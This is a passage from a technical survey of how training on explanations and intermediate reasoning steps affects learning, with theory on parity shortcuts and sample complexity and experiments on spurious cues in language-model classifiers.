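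Qiu and colleagues assumed a convenient starting point for each stage of training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar avoided this assumption for the parity of two bits, also called XOR ("exclusive or"), by analysing a network with one hidden layer from random initial weights to the end of training. Their input has d bits, of which two determine the label, a third usually matches the label, and the rest are noise.

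In a very short first phase of training, each hidden neuron's output weight takes the same sign as its weight on the shortcut. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially until the network's answer follows the shortcut on almost every input. The weights on the intended feature also grow at this stage, but the constant push that starts their growth is smaller than the one on the shortcut weights by a factor of about √d.

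Most of training comes after that. The network already fits the examples on which the shortcut works, so its errors there are small, which slows the growth of the shortcut and nearly stops the growth of the intended feature. The network ends up with almost perfect accuracy where the shortcut agrees with the label and almost zero accuracy where it does not. By then it has seen enough examples that it would have learned XOR without the shortcut.

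This theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, so it does not cover the three-bit example. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer a calculation for one idealised neuron and some simulations. In the simulations with more exceptions, some neurons learned the intended feature after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

For the idealised neuron, let m be the share of exceptions, w₀ the initial strength of the intended feature, and γ = ln((1 − m)/m). Once the shortcut has settled, the intended feature takes about ln(√γ/w₀) / (2m(1 − m)γ) units of time to overtake it, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.05, this is about 370 steps for 5% exceptions, 1,200 for 1% and 8,100 for 0.1%. With no exceptions, the intended feature never overtakes the shortcut.

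Parity may exaggerate how cleanly networks learn one feature before the other. Qiu and colleagues also tested staircase functions, in which learning a short product helps with learning a longer one that contains it. Networks learned the shortcut and the intended feature of these functions at the same time, and the learning curves looked more like those on real data.

### What intermediate steps add

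Kim and Suzuki's data have no shortcut, and the only difficulty is finding the relevant bits. The label is the product of those bits, which Kim and Suzuki break into two-way products. For y = x₁·x₂·x₃·x₄, the intermediate steps are a = x₁·x₂ and b = x₃·x₄, and the last step is y = a·b. In general, k relevant bits give a tree of k − 1 two-way products, with the label at the top.

Their model is a one-layer transformer. For each step, its attention takes a weighted average of earlier values, and training has to put the weight on the right two. A fixed function then turns the average into the product of those two values. If the two values are equal, their average is +1 or −1, and the function outputs +1. If they differ, the average is 0 and the output is −1.

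Intermediate targets help because each depends on only two earlier values. The product of the target and the correct pair of values is +1 on every example, while the product with a wrong pair averages nearly zero across examples. There are only 2,016 pairs among 64 bits, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets of 32.

Kim and Suzuki prove that a single gradient update is enough to learn parity, given slightly more than d² examples and a suitably large learning rate. The result requires teacher forcing, in which training supplies the correct values of all earlier steps. Each step is then a separate two-value problem, and the network can learn all of them at once. Language models normally train on written explanations the same way, predicting each token from the correct earlier ones.

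The proved advantage of training with intermediate steps over training on labels alone depends on the amount of data. For exponentially large training sets, training with intermediate steps needs one update, while training on labels alone needs an exponential number of gradient queries. For d^(11+ε) examples, where ε is a positive constant, the lower bound for training on labels alone is only about d^(ε/4) queries.

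Without teacher forcing, the network computes each step from its own earlier outputs, so early mistakes corrupt the later steps. To restore learning, Kim and Suzuki let each step read only from lower levels of the tree, which shortens the chain to log₂ k rounds. They also run the network on extra unlabeled random inputs to check whether each level's outputs are informative. If they aren't, a filter sets the later outputs to zero. With these checks and with weights rounded to integers, the network provably learns the parity in log₂ k updates.

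Experiments with 64 bits, 100,000 examples and smaller learning rates agree with the theory. At k = 32, a network trained only on the labels stayed at a loss of 0.5, the loss it would get by always outputting zero. A network trained on the intermediate steps without teacher forcing or filters improved on some of the steps, but its loss on the final answer never fell below 0.5. Networks trained with teacher forcing solved the task, as did networks trained with the filters, which learned it one level at a time.

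The loss gives every product in the tree the same weight. For k = 32, there are 30 intermediate products and one label, so the explanation has 30 times the label's weight. This corresponds to λ = 1 if the explanation loss sums over steps, and to λ = 30 if it averages over them. Kim and Suzuki did not vary this weighting.

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) finds the same advantage in the number of examples. It trained transformers on parities until they made no validation errors, and reports that written steps exponentially reduced the number of examples needed.

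Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, consider full parity, in which all T input bits matter, so the network has no subset to find. The task is hard because changing any single bit reverses the answer, and a network that computes such a function in a single step has to be very sensitive to its weights. When it writes reasoning steps, it only has to multiply the running product by the next bit at each step. Their upper bound on the error grows linearly with T when the network writes the steps and exponentially when it doesn't.

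This bound is weaker evidence than Kim and Suzuki's theorem. It assumes an idealised learner that finds weights at least as small and as tolerant of small changes as those of a network that Lintilhac and Shaikh constructed by hand. It does not show that gradient descent finds such weights. Also, a large upper bound on the error without intermediate steps doesn't prove that the error itself is large.

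### Written steps and hidden steps

A network that learns to write steps may not be able to answer without them. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), He, Fan and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a finite group, a generalisation of full parity. Models that wrote the running product after each element solved every length tested, up to 128. When the team erased the written products before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance.

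This is unavoidable for some groups, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. On the hardest of these problems, He and colleagues prove that no fixed number of passes can beat guessing once the input is long enough. Full parity is easier, because a shallow circuit that can count can compute it. If a model fails at parity without its written steps, it has kept its intermediate results in the text, although its layers could in principle have held them.

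Gradually removing the intermediate steps during training can teach a transformer to compute them internally. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a four-layer transformer learned the parity of 16 relevant bits out of 30. Training began with all the steps visible, then replaced half of the remaining steps with blanks at each stage. The loss jumped at every change and soon fell back to nearly zero. By the end, the model got every validation example right from the input bits alone. Each layer attended to the pairs it had to multiply, so the four layers were computing the four levels of the tree of pairwise products.

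This matters for methods that use the explanation only as an extra training target, as the odd-one-out agents did. These methods depend on the hidden layers carrying out the steps, so the network needs enough layers and a training procedure that makes those layers learn them.

### Traces that order the steps differently

All these results come from traces with the same structure in every example. People who explain their reasoning may mention the same facts in different orders, and for parity any order is correct. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, measured how much this variation hurts learning.

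Their traces give the running product of the relevant bits. If the order is fixed, the change at a given step corresponds to the same input bit in every example. The seventh change, for example, has correlation 1 with one bit and 0 with all the others, so about log d examples are enough to identify the whole subset. If each trace uses its own random order, the seventh change has a correlation of only 1/k with each relevant bit, or 0.02 for k = 50. The trace then gives the number of relevant bits that are −1, but no further information about which bits are relevant.

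Joshi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on parities of 100 bits, of which k = 50, 75 or 90 were relevant, using three random seeds per setting. The models reached 100% accuracy with one fixed order and with random orders. The number of examples needed to pass 95% accuracy barely changed with k when the order was fixed, but it was higher with random orders and rose almost in proportion to k.

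They also prove that, for k up to d/2, any method needs at least about k log(d/k)/log k examples when the orders are random. This bound does not explain the growth in the experiments. Its general form requires about 17 examples for k = 50 and 7 for k = 90, because 100 bits have far fewer subsets of size 90 than of size 50. Both numbers are far below the 256 examples in a single training batch. The growth looks more like that of the number of examples needed by a simple algorithm they analyse, which adds up the changes in each trace and needs on the order of k log d examples.

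For parity, then, mixed orders slow learning but don't prevent it. Joshi and colleagues construct other functions that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn from an unsorted mixture of correct traces, even though traces from any one source would be enough.

### The shortcut at the last step

None of these analyses combines explanation targets with a spurious feature. Kim and Suzuki draw all their input bits independently, and both Qiu et al. and LaBonte and Muthukumar train on labels alone.

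Adding the bit s to Kim and Suzuki's data would not be enough to join them. The fixed function in their transformer outputs +1 whether a single bit is +1 or −1, so the network could not copy s into its answer, as an ordinary network could, even if s matched every label.

Still, the two theories together suggest that a shortcut would interfere at the last step. When training supplies the correct earlier steps, that step is just y = a·b, the product of two known values. If the input also contains a bit that usually matches y, the last step is the same as the three-bit example and very close to the XOR problem of LaBonte and Muthukumar.

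The intermediate steps would help a lot, because they reduce a product of 32 bits to a product of two. By Qiu and colleagues' formula, that removes most of the shortcut's advantage at the start of training. But copying one bit is still easier than multiplying two, and in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem the shortcut prevails over a two-bit product when exceptions are rare enough. A larger λ puts more emphasis on computing a and b correctly. It affects the choice between a·b and s only through weights that the last step shares with the earlier ones, and neither theory covers how strong that effect is.

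## How many labelled examples an explanation can replace

Parity shows that labels can determine the right rule even when gradient descent fails to find it. In statistical learning theory, we ignore the optimiser and count how many labelled examples are needed before every rule that still fits them is a good one. We can then measure an explanation's value by the number of labelled examples it replaces.

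### Ruling out hypotheses

A hypothesis is one candidate rule, and the hypothesis class H is the set of all rules the learner considers. Suppose one of them is right, and the learner picks any rule that fits all its training examples. A rule that gives the wrong label on more than a share ε of inputs fits m labelled examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m. Adding this up over the whole class gives the standard result. To reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

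m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

labelled examples. If the examples come with explanations, a hypothesis has to reproduce those too, and bad hypotheses can fail sooner.

In this example, each input has four bits, and the label is 1 if two particular bits are both 1. The explanation gives the values of those two bits from left to right. The correct pair is the first and second bits, but the learner has six pairs to choose from. The table shows the explanation and label that each pair produces for two inputs.

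| Pair of bits | Input 1010 | Input 1011 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd (correct) | "1, 0", label 0 | "1, 0", label 0 |
| 1st and 3rd | "1, 1", label 1 | "1, 1", label 1 |
| 1st and 4th | "1, 0", label 0 | "1, 1", label 1 |
| 2nd and 3rd | "0, 1", label 0 | "0, 1", label 0 |
| 2nd and 4th | "0, 0", label 0 | "0, 1", label 0 |
| 3rd and 4th | "1, 0", label 0 | "1, 1", label 1 |

The first label rules out one wrong pair, while the first explanation rules out three. After both inputs, a learner with only labels has three pairs left, and a learner with explanations has only the correct one.

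Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turn this into a general measure. For a hypothesis h and the correct hypothesis h*, they define

I(h*, h) = −ln P[h and h* give the same explanation and the same label]

where P is the probability over random inputs. The CoT information I(ε), named after chain of thought, is the smallest value of I(h*, h) among all hypotheses whose label is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. It describes the bad hypothesis that is hardest to catch. Such a hypothesis fits m explained examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)), so the sample size becomes

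m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

With explanations, the bound changes only in that I(ε) replaces ε, so one explained example can replace about I(ε)/ε labelled ones. In the four-bit task, the closest wrong pairs give the wrong label on a quarter of inputs but the wrong explanation on half, so I(ε) is ln 2, or about 0.69. By these bounds, finding the right pair with 95% probability takes about 7 explained examples or 19 labelled ones.

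The advantage grows quickly as the label depends on more bits. With k relevant bits, the closest wrong rule mislabels only one input in 2^k but gets half the explanations wrong. At k = 10, one explained example can replace about 710 labelled ones. However, a rule that always answers 0 is right on 99.9% of inputs in that task, so the labels replaced are those needed to get the remaining 0.1% right.

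I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so explanations cannot increase the number of examples required as long as the class contains a hypothesis that gets all the labels and explanations right. They cannot help if the class pairs every way of explaining with every way of labelling, because a correct explanation then gives no information about the label. Altabaa and colleagues also prove that with fewer than ln(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, some bad hypothesis still fits all the examples with probability at least δ.

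### How large the saving is

Altabaa and colleagues used finite automata for their main simulation. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a few states according to a fixed table, and accepts the string if it ends in a particular state. The label is whether it accepts, and the explanation lists the states it visited. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that learning the automaton without errors would take about 600 times fewer examples with explanations than with labels alone. Across 500 trials, the actual reduction was between a hundredfold and a thousandfold.

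A second simulation gave a much smaller saving, about fivefold, where the theory predicted sixfold. Each new bit came from a weighted sum of the previous eight bits, and after 16 such steps the last bit was the label. In both simulations the learner listed every hypothesis and chose at random among those that fitted, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

Other work studies how the number of examples needed grows with the length of a reasoning trace. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) considers a fixed rule that produces each token from the earlier ones. If the learner sees whole traces, the number of examples does not depend on their length. If it sees only final answers, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to the length, or follow almost any rate in between. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive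 Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) sharpens the first result by showing that learning whole traces needs no more examples, up to a constant, than learning a single next token needs in the worst case.

These results assume that the input determines the trace. When a model samples its tokens at random, a general bound in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) requires the next-token rule to be M times as accurate for traces of M tokens. The advantage also depends on how the learner gets its data. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) cites a proof by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie that, in reinforcement learning, learning from feedback on outcomes alone is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on each step, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

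Counting examples can understate how much explanations help in practice. Joshi and colleagues describe a class of repeated threshold rules for which a moderate number of final answers contains enough information to learn the rule. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from those answers, but full traces from a single source make learning easy.

### Explanations as limits on the gradient

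A highlight gives the network no text to write, so it has to be used differently. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a restriction on the model's input gradient. This gradient measures how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly, so "ignore the background" means that the gradient should be near zero on background pixels. Excluding models that violate the restriction leaves the learner a smaller class of models to search.

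Their bound uses Rademacher complexity, R_n, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on n inputs. Let H_τ be the models that satisfy the constraint up to an average slack τ. With plenty of explained inputs, the error of the learned model is at most about

(lowest error in H_τ) + 2R_n(H_τ) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/(2n))

A stricter constraint lowers the second term, but it can raise the first if the explanation is imperfect, because H_τ may then no longer contain a good classifier.

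For a linear model, it is easy to calculate how many labels a highlight saves. The model's complexity bound is BC/√n, where n is the number of labelled examples, B limits the size of the weights, and C² is the average squared length of the input. If the background accounts for 90% of C² and the model must ignore it, it can reach the same bound with a tenth as many labels.

For a network with one layer of m hidden units, Pukdee and colleagues analyse a much stronger explanation, which requires the model's gradient to stay within τ of a target network's gradient at almost every input. Each hidden unit switches on at some boundary in the input space, and the gradient jumps there by the size of the unit's weight. If the target has a unit with the same boundary, the two weights can differ by at most τ. Otherwise nothing cancels the jump, so the weight must be smaller than τ. The complexity is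 therefore at most 3τmC/√n, compared with 2BC/√n without the constraint, where B now limits the sum of the units' absolute weights.

The new bound is better only if τ < 2B/(3m), which is two thirds of the average weight per unit when the weights add up to B. If τ is a tenth of that average, the bound needs about 44 times fewer labels. But the explanation already contains most of the information about the function being learned. These networks have no bias terms, so the gradient at an input, multiplied by the input, equals the output, and anyone who knew the exact gradient everywhere could compute the function without labels.

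In experiments with 20 explained inputs, exact gradients helped most when labels were scarce. Pukdee and colleagues also tested rough explanations on YouTube and Yelp comments, using the gradient of a simple keyword rule, such as one that treats "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. Their method repeatedly moves the model towards one that satisfies the explanation constraint, then trains it on that model's predictions for unlabelled inputs. This beat the alternatives in most settings. Adding the explanation penalty to the label loss, with a weight λ, worked less well, and in the network experiment, models trained that way satisfied the constraint less well on new inputs.

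### Rationales for preferences

Developers often train language models on preference data, where each example contains a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response is better. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds a machine-written reason for each preference and trains the model to predict the reason as well as the preference.

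Their theorem bounds the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. Let S be the prompt and responses, Z the preference, R the rationale and θ the trained weights. The mutual information I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The two bounds are

without rationales: √((2σ²/n) · [I(θ; Z) + I(θ; S | Z)])

with rationales: √((2σ²/n) · [I(θ; Z) + κ + η])

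where n is the number of examples and σ describes the spread of the losses. The term I(θ; S | Z) is what the weights absorb from the prompt and responses beyond the preference itself, which can include accidental details of the training set. With rationales, the theorem assumes that the weights take at most a small amount κ from S beyond what Z and R already contain. Just and colleagues give only a partial argument for this assumption. The last term, η, limits H(R | Z), the uncertainty about the rationale that remains once the preference is known. Rationales improve the bound if κ + η is smaller than I(θ; S | Z), so a rationale full of irrelevant detail can make it worse.

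The theorem fits the training method poorly. It describes a model that reads the rationale before predicting the preference, but the loss trains the model to produce the rationale, and users of the finished model don't supply one. The theorem also treats all detail in a rationale as a drawback. A rationale like "the first response is better", which merely restates the preference, has the lowest η. By the CoT information measure, such a rationale is worthless, because every hypothesis with the right label reproduces it. To distinguish an accurate response from a merely long one, a rationale must carry information that the preference lacks.

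They also analyse how much information the rationale adds about the preference beyond what the prompt and responses provide. This is zero if the rationale supports either response at random and highest if it always supports the preferred one, but it cannot exceed the uncertainty that the prompt and responses leave about the preference. When they leave none, as with the running and sleeping dogs, the measure is zero for any rationale, although a network could still rely on the wrong feature.

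In the experiments, training with rationales required fewer preference pairs. Just and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o, a larger language model, compare its responses with those it gave before preference training. With ordinary preference training, the model levelled off after 9,000 pairs, when it won about 60% of comparisons. With rationales, it reached that win rate after 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. General rationales, which mentioned qualities such as clarity or conciseness, worked faster than detailed ones, as the theorem would suggest.

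Bad rationales did far more damage than the theorem can explain. A model trained with rationales shuffled among the examples won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the originals. But shuffling can raise H(R | Z) by at most one bit, because a choice between two responses contains no more than that. A model trained on rationales rewritten to mean the opposite won 10% of comparisons, while the model trained on the originals won 87%. A reason that always supports the worse response identifies the better one just as reliably as a correct reason does, so mutual information does not distinguish the two.

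### A shortcut that is always right in training

All these bounds measure error on inputs like those in training. If a shortcut is always right on such inputs, a rule that relies on it makes no errors, so the rule counts as a good hypothesis under these bounds.

Pukdee and colleagues define the "goodness" of an explanation as the reduction in complexity minus any increase in the lowest achievable error. That reduction shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows, so by this definition an explanation has no value once labels are plentiful, even if only the explanation separates the intended feature from the shortcut.

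Altabaa and colleagues also define a version of CoT information for test inputs that come from a different distribution than the training inputs. It takes the minimum over hypotheses that are wrong on the test inputs, but still measures their agreement with h* on the training inputs. If some hypothesis fits every training label and explanation but is wrong on the test inputs, the CoT information is zero and no number of training examples is enough.

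The three-bit parity example shows when this happens. The label is y = x₁·x₂, and the explanation states x₁ and x₂. The shortcut s equals y throughout training but is random at test time.

| Hypothesis | Written as x₁ | Written as x₂ | Label | Training labels it fits | Training explanations it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | x₁ | x₂ | x₁·x₂ | all | all |
| Shortcut only | s | +1 | s | all | half |
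| Separate label | x₁ | x₂ | s | all | all |
| Disguised shortcut | s·x₂ | x₂ | product of the written values | all | all |

The explanation quickly rules out the hypothesis that uses only s. As in the earlier toy networks, no value of λ rules out a hypothesis that produces the correct explanation but takes the label from s, because both it and the intended rule have zero explanation loss.

Requiring the label to follow from the written values rules out predicting the label separately, but it still allows the disguised shortcut. In training, s·x₂ equals x₁·x₂·x₂, which is x₁. A hypothesis that writes s·x₂ for x₁ therefore writes the right values and multiplies them correctly, but its answer is always s. A network would probably learn to copy x₁ first because that is simpler, but the sample-size bound doesn't account for this tendency of gradient descent.

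The result changes if the training data contains exceptions. Suppose s is wrong in 5% of training examples and the learner must fit every example. A single exception then rules out every rule that answers with s, and the learner needs about 59 examples for a 95% chance of seeing one. Explanations don't reduce that number, because the two shortcut rules that survive them fail only on the same 5%.

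Matching the explanation rules out a shortcut when the same mechanism must produce both the explanation and the label, and the training explanations fully reveal that mechanism. Automata meet these conditions because the list of visited states reveals the transition table, which determines the answer for every string. If the training strings are random and long enough to cover every transition, Altabaa and colleagues' bound holds for test strings of any length. In a simulation with training strings of five symbols, the information stayed relatively high for longer test strings.

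Unlike a written explanation, a gradient constraint can rule out all three shortcut rules in the table, even if s is always right in training. It requires the label not to change with s, so it covers what would happen if s were different.

But the gradient describes only the effect of small changes in the input. A network with bias terms can be flat around s = −1 and s = +1 and rise steeply between them. Its gradient with respect to s is then zero on every training input, even though s determines the answer. Pukdee and colleagues' theorem for networks avoids this problem by assuming that the data reach every region between the units' boundaries, but a perfect shortcut can leave some of those regions without data.

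### Wrong and incomplete explanations

The guarantee that explanations never hurt holds only if some hypothesis can reproduce them. Altabaa and colleagues give an example in which one hypothesis gets every label right but none can produce any of the explanations. If the learner counts an example as wrong whenever its label or its explanation is wrong, every hypothesis has an error of 100%, so the learner may pick any of them, even though training on labels alone would have worked.

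A weighted sum of separate losses avoids this tie, since the label term still favours the right hypothesis. But with word-by-word losses, some hypotheses will imitate the bad explanations better than others, and a large λ can favour one of those over a hypothesis that predicts the labels better. Altabaa and colleagues suggest using learning rules that balance the two errors, but leave this to future work.

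Correct explanations can cause the same difficulty if they come from people who reason differently, because a single hypothesis may not fit them all. Joshi and colleagues show that learning can be computationally hard even when every trace is labelled with its source. The learner can model each source separately, but if the choice of source depends on the input in a complicated way, it may fail to pick the right model for a new input.

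Missing steps do less harm in the automata. When Altabaa and colleagues revealed only the first few visited states, the information at first rose with each extra state, then levelled off, so the early states provided most of it.

Leaving out part of the intended feature is more serious. If the explanation in the parity example gives only x₂, it doesn't determine the label, so the learner has to let the label depend on the input as well. This again allows the rule that writes x₂ correctly but answers with s. If the explanations name s as the reason, a learner with a separate label output can still choose x₁·x₂, but one that must derive its label from the explanation can only use s.

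## Text classifiers that write explanations: tests on inference and commonsense questions

The sample-size results assume that explanations follow from the right rule. Crowd workers write explanations in their own words, and their data contains thousands of weak shortcuts instead of one. Ross and colleagues trained more than 700 language models on such data. Learning to write explanations mainly helped when labelled examples were scarce, and it often increased reliance on shortcuts when labelled examples were plentiful.

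The tests used two sizes each of the pretrained models T5, BART and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. The tasks were inference on SNLI, with human explanations from e-SNLI, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions such as where to get a dog, with options like "pet store" and "park". Some models learned to output only the label, and others the label and then an explanation. The explanation models also trained on a label-only copy of every example. Training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples for inference and from 1,000 to 7,598 for commonsense questions, with five or ten random seeds per setting.

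### Finding the words that give labels away

To find spurious words, Ross and colleagues used a statistical test from Matt Gardner and colleagues. The test assumes that a single word should not reveal the label. If a word appears in n training inputs and a share p̂ of them have a particular label, the word's score for that label is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share we would expect if the word had nothing to do with the label. For SNLI's three labels, p₀ is 1/3. Any word that scores above 2 counts as a cue.

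The score grows with the number of occurrences, so it measures the certainty of an association rather than its strength. Poliak and colleagues counted 108 occurrences of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions, which gives a score of about 12. The score of 80.68 in the full training set would need about 4,800 occurrences with the same percentage in contradictions. A word that common would pass the threshold if only 34.7% of its pairs shared the same label.

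This low bar explains why SNLI has 3,496 cues, including "for" and "to" for neutral and "cat" for contradiction. The strongest cue, with a score of 140, is word overlap. When at least 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, the label tends to be entailment. CommonsenseQA has only 43 cues, and the highest score is 3.5, for "fountain". About one in 44 words unrelated to the label would pass the threshold by chance, so some of these 43 may be false positives.

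Ross and colleagues excluded from the hard and easy subsets every item whose cues pointed to both right and wrong labels, so only 409 of the nearly 10,000 SNLI test pairs remained. With 76 easy pairs, a single answer changes the easy score by 1.3 percentage points.

They also tested the inference models on HANS and on the pairs that people had edited to change the label. A HANS-style item might pair "The lawyer thanked the judge" with "The judge thanked the lawyer", which use the same words, but the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

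Word counts show which cues a model could use. To see how training on such a cue changes the model itself, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined hidden layers in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They selected Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "movie" was negative, then trained the language model RoBERTa on the labels. Before this training, the words closest to "movie" in the model's representations included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed".

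To measure the change, Chew and colleagues took the 100 words nearest to a given word before and after training and gave them to a second classifier, trained on unfiltered reviews. Its predictions shifted by an average of 67.4 percentage points for the neighbours of "movie", but by only 0.03 for those of "film", which the selection had not tied to a label. Penalising changes to the pretrained representations cut the shift for "movie" to 2.28 points. An explanation loss might also counteract the shift, because writing about a movie requires the ordinary meaning of the word, but Chew and colleagues did not test this.

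### Help with little data, harm with more

The table gives Ross and colleagues' inference results for 1,000 training examples, with standard errors. The gap is accuracy on easy items minus accuracy on hard ones, so a smaller gap suggests less reliance on cues.

| Model | Full test, labels only | Change with explanations | Hard items, labels only | Change with explanations | Gap, labels only | Change with explanations |
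|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 75.4% | +0.2 ± 0.2 | 56.9% | +1.4 ± 0.5 | 25.4 | −2.7 ± 1.7 |
| BART-large | 84.6% | +1.1 ± 0.2 | 73.8% | +2.0 ± 0.9 | 14.7 | −2.0 ± 1.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 66.4% | +1.1 ± 0.7 | 47.6% | +3.6 ± 2.2 | 33.4 | −3.9 ± 4.0 |
| T5-large | 84.0% | +0.3 ± 0.2 | 75.5% | −0.4 ± 1.1 | 10.5 | +2.1 ± 2.3 |

The gains are small. Only the two BART models improve on hard items by more than twice the standard error, and none of the changes in the gap is that large. HANS is not very informative at this data size, because all four models score between 50% and 53% without explanations, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

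With more data, the effect reversed for every BART and GPT-2 model except BART-large. Explanations lowered accuracy on the hard items and on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and they widened the gap. Results for the T5 models were inconsistent. Explanations hurt both models on HANS at every data size but narrowed T5-large's gap with 5,000 or more examples.

On CommonsenseQA, explanations generally helped the larger BART and GPT-2 models but tended to hurt the other four when they were trained on all 7,598 examples. Most of the gains with little data were no bigger than their standard errors. Ross and colleagues suggest that explanations may matter less here because the dataset contains fewer cues.

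Larger models benefited more, or suffered less, than smaller ones of the same family, but size did not predict the effect across families. One possible reason is that the families were pretrained differently. BART learned to repair damaged text, GPT-2 learned to predict the next word, and these T5 models learned both tasks, one after the other.

Ross and colleagues tested whether the effect of explanations on robustness simply follows their effect on ordinary accuracy, by correlating the changes on different tests across all models and data sizes. The correlation between the change in ordinary accuracy and the change on a robustness test was as low as 0.496. Squared, this means that changes in ordinary accuracy account for about a quarter of the variation in the changes on that test. The true link may be closer, because noise from the small subsets weakens such correlations. The changes on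 two of the robustness tests, HANS and the edited pairs, had a correlation of only 0.271.

### Reasons for the answer and reasons against the others

CommonsenseQA comes with several kinds of human explanation. Positive explanations give reasons why the right answer is right (e.g. a pet store sells animals), and negative ones give reasons why the other options are wrong (e.g. dogs in a park are strays). A third kind combines the two in one paragraph.

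With 1,000 examples, BART-large's baseline accuracy on hard items was 49%. Positive explanations raised it by 2.2 points, while negative explanations lowered it by 3.7 points and combined explanations by 1.7. Negative and combined explanations are about twice as long as positive ones, but they still did not improve accuracy when cut to the positive ones' maximum length. Ross and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how closely the text relates to the right answer, since a negative explanation is mostly about the wrong ones.

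Which type of explanation helps most depends on the model. GPT-2 medium gained more from combined explanations (2.1 points on hard items) than from positive ones (0.9), and even negative ones didn't hurt it. The content of the explanations still matters in general, because scrambled explanations made BART-large worse on the hard items.

### Planted cues and explanations that come first

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) reached a far more favourable conclusion in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. Their models wrote the explanation before the label, and their training sets contained one cue that always predicted the correct label.

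Ludan and colleagues planted the cue by selecting examples. In a typical training set, all 500 examples with one label had a plural first noun, and none of the 500 with the other label did. Other cues were above-average length, a first verb in the present tense, and membership in a group of similar texts found by an algorithm. The test sets were ordinary samples of 500 examples. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured the correlation between the model's answers and the cue, which is 1 if the answers follow the cue completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

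Their main model was the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The table averages its results over the four cues.

| Task | Accuracy without a cue: labels only / explanations | Accuracy with a planted cue: labels only / explanations | Correlation with the cue: labels only / explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts (CREAK) | 84.2% / 85.0% | 69.1% / 79.1% | 0.54 / 0.23 |
| Inference (e-SNLI) | 91.6% / 89.2% | 71.4% / 84.4% | 0.49 / 0.18 |
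| Choosing the sensible sentence (ComVE) | 97.0% / 95.6% | 91.9% / 91.7% | 0.14 / 0.09 |
| Spotting offensive posts (SBIC) | 79.0% / 75.0% | 68.4% / 70.8% | 0.37 / 0.29 |

On inference, the planted cue lowered the label-only model's score by about 20 points and the explanation model's by about 5. For offensive posts, Ludan and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.161 for the explanation model, but their four individual values average 0.29, so the effect is weaker than they report.

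Explanations helped most when the label-only model relied heavily on the cue. On ComVE, the label-only model barely used it, so there was little to correct. When the model doesn't rely on a cue, learning to write explanations mostly makes the task harder.

Training on explanations failed for one cue, a username mentioned in every offensive training post. With explanations, the correlation between the model's answers and the cue fell only from 0.991 to 0.915, and accuracy dropped from 42.6% to 38.3%. This is probably because explanations for harmless posts can be as uninformative as "this post does not imply anything offensive", which a model can write based only on the absence of a username. By contrast, when the cue on e-SNLI was a word for a woman or girl, explanations raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6%.

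Ludan and colleagues also varied the quality of the explanations. When they swapped explanations among examples with the same label, about a quarter of the accuracy gain remained. Explanations from GPT-3, which was given the correct label and ten human examples to start from, raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations.

A simpler remedy also recovered much of the lost accuracy. Ludan and colleagues prompted the label-only e-SNLI models with ten ordinary examples, in which the cue did not predict the label. Average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.8%, but only to 74.4% when the examples included explanations.

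### Why the headlines differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the strength of the cue. For e-SNLI and the cue based on groups of similar texts, Ludan and colleagues varied the correlation between cue and label in the training data:

| Correlation between cue and label | Labels only, 1,000 examples | Change with explanations | Labels only, 4,000 examples | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
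| 0.2 | 91.4% | −4.6 | 94.4% | −4.6 |
| 0.6 | 85.8% | −3.0 | 90.8% | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 84.2% | +2.8 | 88.4% | +1.4 |
| 0.9 | 81.0% | +5.8 | 83.2% | +7.8 |
| 1.0 | 61.4% | +18.4 | 58.8% | +28.8 |

With two equally common labels, a correlation of 0.6 means that the cue agrees with the label 80% of the time, and 0.8 means 90%. Explanations start to help somewhere between these two correlations. In the main experiment, the same setting with a perfect cue and 1,000 examples gave 70.6% with labels only and 89.2% with explanations, each about nine points higher than in this table, so small differences in the table mean little.

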